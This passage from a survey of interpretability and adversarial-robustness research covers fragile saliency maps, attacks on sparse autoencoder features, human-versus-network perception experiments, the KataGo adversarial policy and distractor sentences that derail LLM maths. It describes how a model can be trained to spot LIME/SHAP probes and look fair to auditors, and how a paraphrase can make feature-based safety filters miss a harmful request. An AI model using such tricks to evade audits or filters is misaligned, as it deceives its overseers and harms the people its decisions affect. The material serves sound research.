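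All these tests normally use inputs that nobody has chosen to cause trouble. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the usual adversarial attack on the explanation itself. If I(x) is the saliency map for a picture x, and D measures the difference between two maps, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max over δ of D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label.

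"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. In the published examples, the altered photograph looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but the bright part of the saliency map has moved to something a person wouldn't consider important. The paper gives a medical example in which a doctor uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, and an invisible change to the scan could move the spot without changing the diagnosis.

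*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why this is possible. A network built from ReLU units is made up of flat pieces, so its output changes smoothly while its gradient jumps from one piece to the next. The simplest case is a network that outputs the larger of two inputs, which takes a single ReLU:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

For the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a saliency map gives all the credit to the first input. For (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map gives all the credit to the second.

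Both maps correctly describe how the output would respond to a tiny further change. But the first map doesn't show that the network generally relies on the first input. A successful attack of this kind therefore shows that an explanation doesn't hold even for nearly identical inputs, but it doesn't show whether the method or the network is the cause.

An explanation can also stay the same when it should change, as when a map still highlights a dog's ears and snout after an attack has changed the label to "truck". A model's designer can even make its explanations look harmless when the model is not. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this with LIME, the method that revealed the snow behind the wolves, and with a similar method called SHAP. Both methods alter an input many times and fit a simple formula to the model's outputs, but many of the altered inputs look nothing like real data. A dishonest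 bank could train a model to detect these inputs and give fair decisions on them while discriminating against real applicants, and an auditor using either method would find nothing wrong.

### Attacks on sparse autoencoder features

Attacking language models requires a different method because text can't change by tiny amounts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added only one token. They tried each position in turn, looking for the token that would most disrupt the list of active features. On average, the overlap with the original list fell to roughly 20% to 30%. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

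To test whether the attack had changed the model's own representation, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect a broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attack. They concluded that the autoencoder was much more fragile than the model. That is probably right for these broad concepts, but the features also cover many finer details that a probe for harmfulness reveals little about, and a new token may have changed some of those details in the model itself.

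Ordinary rewording had less effect. When a language model replaced one token with a synonym, the overlap fell by about 30%, and none of the individual features being tracked switched on or off.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied rewording in five families of open models, with both sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, using the Jaccard index:

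J = (features on both lists) / (features on at least one list).

Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have a J of 10/30, or 0.33. After a single synonym replacement, J ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the tool. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen indicated the biological sense of "culture". After a paraphrase, they indicated workplace culture, and a safety filter that relied on them would have let the request through.

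As with robust accuracy, a stronger attack might lower these figures. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification to prove a limit on how far an autoencoder's output can differ from the activations it is supposed to reproduce. The limit holds for every point in a region around the input. They retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to lower this limit, which fell by about 90%. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

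They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. A faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. An autoencoder that reports the same harmless features for every input would be easy to build and would survive every attack on its feature list, but it would be useless. Stability therefore counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also passes the other tests.

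### When several explanations pass

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the right kind would narrow it down to a single value. Explanations of neural networks often aren't identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

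One tiny network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. It found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

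Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large models, which have to do many things, may therefore be less ambiguous than these small networks, but nobody has shown this.

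The huge totals overstate the problem somewhat, because many of the circuits overlap and they only had to give the right output when run alone. In the earlier example with two copying units, A alone, B alone and both together all pass that test. Adding interventions that set each unit to 0 or 1 leaves only the explanation that includes both. Better experiments can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, while a preference for simple explanations can't always help, since A and B are equally simple. But some ambiguity can remain even after demanding interventions, as it did with the 159 matches.

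Designers can try to avoid the problem by making a network calculate its answer from the explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built image classifiers whose score for a class is

score = a + Σ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ.

Each zᵢ is a pixel value, each πᵢ(x) is a weight that the network computes for that picture, and a is an offset. The weights serve as the explanation, and they certainly produce the score. But in one version, the network classified pictures of simple shapes accurately while its weights picked out the relevant shape barely better than chance. An early part of the network had apparently already determined the classification, and the weights only passed it on. An explanation can therefore be true of the last step and still omit the important part of the process.

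Researchers can reject an explanation that fails a test even when non-identifiability prevents them from choosing among the rest. If covering a dog's ears and snout doesn't change the label, the network didn't need them to label that picture. Researchers can also rely on whatever the remaining explanations have in common. Engineers, for example, can use either of two formulations of classical mechanics because both make the same predictions, though they describe the world in different terms.

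Several incompatible circuits might pass every test as explanations of the bank's network that refuses everyone who fills in the form in capital letters. If they all imply that retyping the form in lower case would reverse the decision, and it does, the applicant knows what to do and the bank knows what to fix, without either needing to know which neurons detected the capitals.

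## Measuring where human and machine judgement part

A person can label an adversarial image correctly and still be slightly swayed by the change. Researchers long assumed that such images barely affect people, because anyone who looks at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog. Measuring the effect takes experiments with people, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters ask them to do.

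### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of noise, and had them press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The attack changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit. The changes were visible on a screen, but people with time to look generally still gave the right answer.

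Any blotches make a picture harder to read, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned the alteration upside down before adding it. It kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. Most people did worse with the upright alteration than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage.

In another test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the label the alteration was aimed at more than half the time. An alteration that only hid the aeroplane would not have favoured either label, so it must have contained something that looked slightly dog-like to people too.

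The effect on people was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that the alteration raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to create it.

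### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled strange pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of these were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled "bagel". When 200 people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

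Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the 88% figure relies on a lenient definition of agreement. Someone who guesses at random on 48 pictures with 48 labels will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. About 26% of random guessers would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so this method would count 45% of them as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched the machine on even half the pictures.

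Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement. Tasks with different numbers of options are still hard to compare, but one can suppose that a person sees what the machine saw in a share k of the pictures and guesses at random on the rest. Then

agreement = k + (1 − k) × chance,

so k = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Task | Average agreement | Chance | k |
|---|---|---|---|
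| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Images like television static, 8 options | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |

The first three rows use the same 48 images. If people saw what the machine saw, k should stay about the same, but it falls from 48% to 8%. A more likely explanation is that people rule out labels that obviously don't fit. A golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but that doesn't help much when the list also includes other round or golden things.

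Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people would still choose a network's label for a picture when the wrong labels shared the picture's obvious features. For example, people saw a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. On static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was no better than chance.

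Human and machine judgement still agree on a few fooling images, which resemble what the network labelled them, including one that is recognisably a chain-link fence. But Zhou and Firestone's results don't show that people can generally read adversarial images as networks do.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, side by side and asked which looked more like a cat. An attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In other rounds they asked which version looked more like a truck, so a person who always chose the sharper picture would have no advantage.

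With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The bias grew with the size of the change and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points over sizes from 2 to 16. The effects are small, but with 389 participants they are unlikely to be luck. A network that hadn't been used to create the changes made the favoured choice 85.3% of the time at the smallest size. In terms of k, which is 0% at chance and 100% when the favoured version is always chosen, that is about 71% for the network and 4% for people.

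Adversarial changes can therefore contain patterns that human vision also responds to. But people give these patterns very little weight compared with the ears and the snout, and for some kinds of adversarial image nobody has detected any effect on people.

### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

A network can also fail to distinguish things that look completely different to people. In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical. For example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the eye can't tell the mixture from pure yellow light.

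Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activations a(x) that a photograph x produced at one layer. They then started from random noise, x′, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

as small as possible. Once the activations at that layer match, those at every later layer match too, so the network gives both pictures the same label.

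People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They did well on metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell as the layers got deeper and was close to chance for the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. The same happened with speech-recognition networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise.

Any system that recognises dogs has to ignore some differences between pictures, such as the dog's pose. The test allows for this because people only have to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph, not find the two identical. If a network ignored only what people also ignore when they recognise a dog, its metamers would still look like dogs.

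Networks trained without labels had the same mismatch, so training on human labels doesn't explain it. Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained to rely less on texture, and the mismatch was no smaller. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though many from late layers were still unrecognisable. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers, so robustness to small changes is a poor guide to the size of the mismatch.

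Metamers also cause problems for tools that find concepts. A probe or sparse autoencoder attached to a late layer receives almost the same numbers from a photograph of a dog and from its noise-like metamer, so it will detect ears in both. The label "ears" could be right for every ordinary photograph even though the feature responds to something much broader.

### When only the network still recognises the picture

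Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. The change must be large, and the network must still give the correct label:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y.

Here f(x′) is the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, Borji raised ε to 16, whereas changing every colour value by the usual 8/255 gives a distance of only about 1.7. Borji tested the pictures on five people and on a second network not used in the attack.

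| Size of change | Attacked network | Second network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% |

The gap of 92 percentage points in the last row rests on only 12 human judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for people's 8% runs from 0% to 25%. People could also answer "cannot tell", and did so 83% of the time at this size, so they mostly didn't mistake the picture for something else. The network scored 100% because Borji kept only pictures that it still labelled correctly. The result shows that such pictures exist and are easy to make, but not that the network is generally better than people at recognising noisy pictures.

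Borji used the second network as a stand-in for people because the human sample was so small. The stand-in's results support the claim that there is a gap but probably understate its size, since the stand-in was right about half the time on pictures that people could hardly ever identify. It was also much more accurate on the altered pictures than on pictures with random noise of the same size, while in the human pilot this difference was too small to separate from chance.

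### Comparing mistakes

All these experiments use pictures made to expose a difference. Another approach is to compare the mistakes that people and networks make on the same ordinary or degraded pictures. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether their mistakes match, because two systems that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same pictures or on different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of pictures on which both systems are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

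c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, so c_obs is 0.80. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pictures, so

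κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as the share of pictures on which one system copies whether the other was right or wrong. When the two systems are equally accurate, a κ of 0.375 is what you would get if one did this on 37.5% of pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. If the network improves to 95% while the person stays at 80%, they must disagree on at least 15 pictures. Chance agreement is now 0.77, so κ can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35, even if the person misses every picture the network misses. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out, a network's score has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low score may therefore mean only that the network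 is much more accurate than the people.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the line drawings and the combined pictures, the consistency between people and networks was close to zero. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. More recent models do better, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 on its own distorted pictures.

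People don't agree perfectly with each other either. Among ten people who looked at silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.489 between pairs, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. At least one model agreed with the group about as well as its most typical members did, so a model can reach the human level of agreement on some tasks.

The broadest recent comparison, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to the machines. It compared 31 models with people on pictures that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. It grouped the distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy and excluded those that left people guessing. People generally agreed with one another more than models agreed with them, and no model came close to the human level overall. Models that combine vision and language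 were the most consistently human-like.

Error consistency doesn't show whether people and models make the same mistake. If a person labels a blurred dog "cat" and a network labels it "truck", error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often people and models gave the same wrong label to pictures that both got wrong, again corrected for chance. Some models came near the human level on this measure for mild distortions, so at least some pictures mislead people and machines in the same way.

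Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in accuracy. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a person and a model may not, and this alone gives pairs of people an advantage. The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a single comparison is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference earlier work had reported between people and machines. When they reanalysed a large benchmark, the general gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not. Xu and colleagues used data from the same benchmark, so their finding that models fall short of people is more secure than their ranking of individual models.

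### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The gap also appears in games, where a mistake is easier to define because one side loses. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat this second program, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the second program's own groups, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

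KataGo chooses moves partly by looking ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. The attack could still succeed when KataGo used up to 10 million visits per move, so too little search doesn't fully explain the losses. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. A newly trained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added that attacker's positions to the training, and another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo using 65,536 visits per move. The attackers used rings with different shapes inside, which a person can handle easily.

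The defence made the attack harder, since the original attacker had won nearly every game. But more than a year after the researchers published the trick, KataGo still hadn't learned the general rule that a ring of stones can die like any other group. The newest version they tested is from May 2024, so the result doesn't show whether later versions have the same weakness.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

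Language models have failed in a similar way on mathematics. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time, by about 17.5 percentage points. Some weaker models lost far more.

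In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found sentences that, unlike the remark about small kiwis, are unrelated to the problem and can be added to the end of any problem. They searched for them on a cheaper model, then tried them on DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A model that usually gets 2% of problems wrong would still get about 95% right.

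All of these models are now old, and their successors are much better at mathematics, so the results don't show how often a model released in late 2026 would subtract the small kiwis. A high score on ordinary problems wouldn't show this either, because the models in both studies also did well on problems without the extra sentence. To find out, researchers would need to test a current model on the same problems with and without the extra sentence, and include new sentences in case the old ones were in its training data.

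People can fall for irrelevant details too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Many combined the numbers to get an answer. They presumably knew that goats have nothing to do with a captain's age, but they also knew that the numbers in a school problem are usually meant to be used. A model trained on thousands of school problems may have picked up the same habit.

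### Competence and performance

The children's answers illustrate the distinction between competence and performance, which Chaz Firestone, of Zhou and Firestone, applied to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Somebody who speaks good French may fail to follow it over a bad telephone line. To conclude that two systems differ in competence, researchers have to rule out the possibility that one of them was merely tested under worse conditions.

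One way to measure where human and machine judgement part is to give people and machines the same constraints. Elsayed and colleagues blurred the machines' input and showed people each picture only briefly, which leaves the brain less time to go back over what it has seen. Zhou and Firestone gave people a fixed list of labels. An image classifier has to choose one of its labels, whereas a person who can answer freely will call a patch of static "static". Comparing that answer with the network's "robin" would make the two seem further apart than they are.

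Eyesight is a harder constraint to match. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, but people can't see a change of one or two steps in that value, so they may ignore a pattern only because they can't see it. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the disagreement. Some attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle. People can see these changes and aren't fooled by them.

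The attacks are also unequal, because an attacker can follow a network's gradient to the most damaging change, but nobody can do that with a brain. The experiments on people used changes designed for networks and measured how well they carried over to people. The robust accuracy of 0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore has no human counterpart, and people may be vulnerable to changes that no one knows how to find. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that came closer to a gradient attack on a brain. Researchers trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the changes were easy to see.

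KataGo's attackers had a similar advantage, because they could practise against a copy of the program that never learned from its defeats. No human champion has faced an opponent with that advantage. Still, people handle the positions that beat KataGo correctly when they see them, and extra search didn't reliably prevent its losses. This suggests that something is missing from what the program learned about Go, and that the losses weren't due only to an unfair test.

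For images, the comparison between 52% and 85.3% is among the fairest available. People and the network made the same kind of choice between two pictures, and the attackers had designed the changes without using either the people or that network. People's attention wanders, which pulls their score towards 50%. But if they were as sensitive as the network, they would have had to guess at random on about 94% of trials to score 52%, and Veerabadran and colleagues had already excluded participants who failed attention checks.

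## Finding the cause of an adversarial failure

Researchers disagree about why networks are so much more sensitive than people to tiny changes in a picture. Some blame patterns that people can't see in the training data. Others blame the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, or the shape of the region of pictures that a network gives the same label. Each explanation has experimental support and makes predictions that an experiment could disprove.

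### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a fooled network is often doing what its training rewarded. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that improves it. If a faint texture predicts "dog" as reliably as ears do, the classifier will use the texture just as readily. An attacker can then alter the texture to indicate a different class without changing the ears.

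Their definition of a feature is broader than the one used so far. It is any function f that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network computes it, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if it still helps after the most damaging change an attacker may make:

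E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that dogs and trucks differ by a faint pattern spread over all 3,072 colour values in a picture. In a dog picture, the pattern raises some values by 2/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount, and in a truck picture it does the opposite. The values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A feature that flips the sign of the values the dog pattern lowers, then averages all the values, has a signal of 2/255, or 0.0078, and noise of 0.25/√3,072, or 0.0045. It picks the right class about 96% of the time, although nobody could see the pattern.

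An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can turn every +2/255 into −6/255. The feature then predicts the wrong class almost every time, and the average of y · f(x) falls from 0.87 to −2.6. Real colour values are not independent, but the example shows how a pattern can be reliable and still easy to reverse.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether attacks change such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then picked a random class for each training picture, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog, altered the picture slightly until the network gave it that label, and saved it with the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

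The new network scored 63.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing, which would have been strong evidence against the proposed explanation.

In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from these pictures to recognise dogs by their ears would call real dogs frogs. The new network still got 43.7% of ordinary pictures right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 with similar results.

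| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, even though its scores are the lowest. Gabriel Goh showed in 2019 that with random labels, the alterations also leak a little robust information about the new class, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is a much less likely explanation with fixed labels, because the features a person can see in the pictures always point to the wrong class.

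The same idea could explain why pictures altered to fool one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The patterns also occur in medical images, not only in photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version of the experiment on five sets of small medical images. The new networks scored 59% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia set, where guessing would give 50%.

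They also measured what a network loses by giving up these features. On PathMNIST, an adversarially trained network scored 76% and an ordinary one 89%. When the researchers degraded the test images with noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained network scored 46% and the ordinary one 25%. The adversarially trained network did better on degraded images in four of the five datasets. Non-robust features therefore seem useful only when new images closely resemble the training images, which may not be the case at a hospital with a different scanner. However, the study tested only artificial damage, not images from another hospital.

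### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

Some attacks work differently. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and a new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim that such features are the only cause.

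Crawford and colleagues call Nakkiran's kind of example an adversarial bug, and measured how common it is in ordinary attacks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an attack changes a pattern that is present in the data, the copies should have learned that pattern too, and their predictions should also change. If the attack exploits a quirk of one network, the copies should hardly react. The score for each altered picture is

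(change in the copies' average prediction) / (typical difference between their predictions for two ordinary pictures of those classes).

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the limit was 3/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual limit of 8/255. With the larger limit, attacks nearly always use patterns that the copies share. On an adversarially trained network, 37% of successful attacks at 8/255 still scored below 0.1.

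Bugs are also more fragile. Crawford and colleagues deliberately built some and applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. The network went back to the right label in 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time.

The score can't fully separate the effects of data and design, because the four copies also share the attacked network's architecture and training method. A weakness caused by the architecture would look like a pattern in the data. The training test helps distinguish the two. New networks trained on the deliberately built bugs scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary pictures, about chance, whereas networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored above chance.

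Another objection is to calling non-robust features "useful". According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that they are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labels and don't carry over to other ways of learning. *Natural Jammers* itself studies unaltered photographs on which non-robust features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. If these findings hold, a non-robust feature is more a shortcut suited to one kind of training than a hidden fact about dogs. But explaining a classifier's errors this way requires only that the classifier relies on such features, and it may still do so if it learned them.

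The idea that the vulnerability lies in the data is harder to defend. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network had a robust accuracy of 42% at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks at 8/255 also worked on the copies, so quirks of one network don't explain the gap. The new network had apparently found non-robust features in pictures meant to exclude them. Which features exist therefore depends on both the pictures and how a network processes them.

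### How small nudges add up

None of this explains what happens inside the network. One candidate is superposition, because features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. To find out how active a target feature t is, later layers in effect measure how far the activations extend in its direction:

reading of t = a_t + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · v_t).

Here a_t is the target's own activation, aᵢ is the activation of another feature, and vᵢ · v_t is the overlap between the two directions. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, and that an attacker changes the input so that each of them becomes active at 0.05. Each adds only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, to the reading. Together they add

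100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

A network can filter out ordinary interference by ignoring readings below, say, 0.2. One unrelated feature that is fully active, at 1, adds only 0.1, so it has no effect. The attack exceeds this threshold because its nudges all push the reading the same way, like the small changes to colour values in the gradient-sign attack.

How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how the changes are limited. If each feature may move by at most 0.05, the attacker can raise the target's reading by 0.05 without overlap and by 0.55 with it. If instead the total change may have a straight-line length of at most 0.5, the same as the 100 nudges combined, the attacker can raise the reading by 0.5 without overlap and by 0.71 with it. Real attackers change pixels, not features directly, so neither comparison applies directly to photographs.

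In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on the toy model that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 versions, varying how often the features were active from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features produced more superposition, as expected, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability at the stage where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

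They also reversed the experiment by training the toy models partly on attacked inputs, which made the models more robust and led them to store fewer features per dimension. The ordinary models had about twice as much interference on average as the robust ones. In the toy model, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition there, not the reverse. They took versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The more robust the network, the better an autoencoder could rebuild its activations from a fixed number of features, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can think of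 no other change that would have this effect. But robust networks may also discard more detail about the picture, which would make their activations simpler and easier to rebuild however the features were arranged.

In the last group of layers, a strong attack with many steps raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack barely changed it. The increase would fit the idea that strong attacks work through many small changes. It might also occur if a strong attack produces activations unlike any that the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct.

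### When robust networks have more features

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but then calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares the number of effective features:

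F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and call any result above 1 superposition.

Adversarial training didn't always reduce F, the number of effective features. On tasks with two classes, F could double, while with ten classes it could fall by as much as 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the late layers had up to four times as many. When the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features for defence, and that one without it has to lose some.

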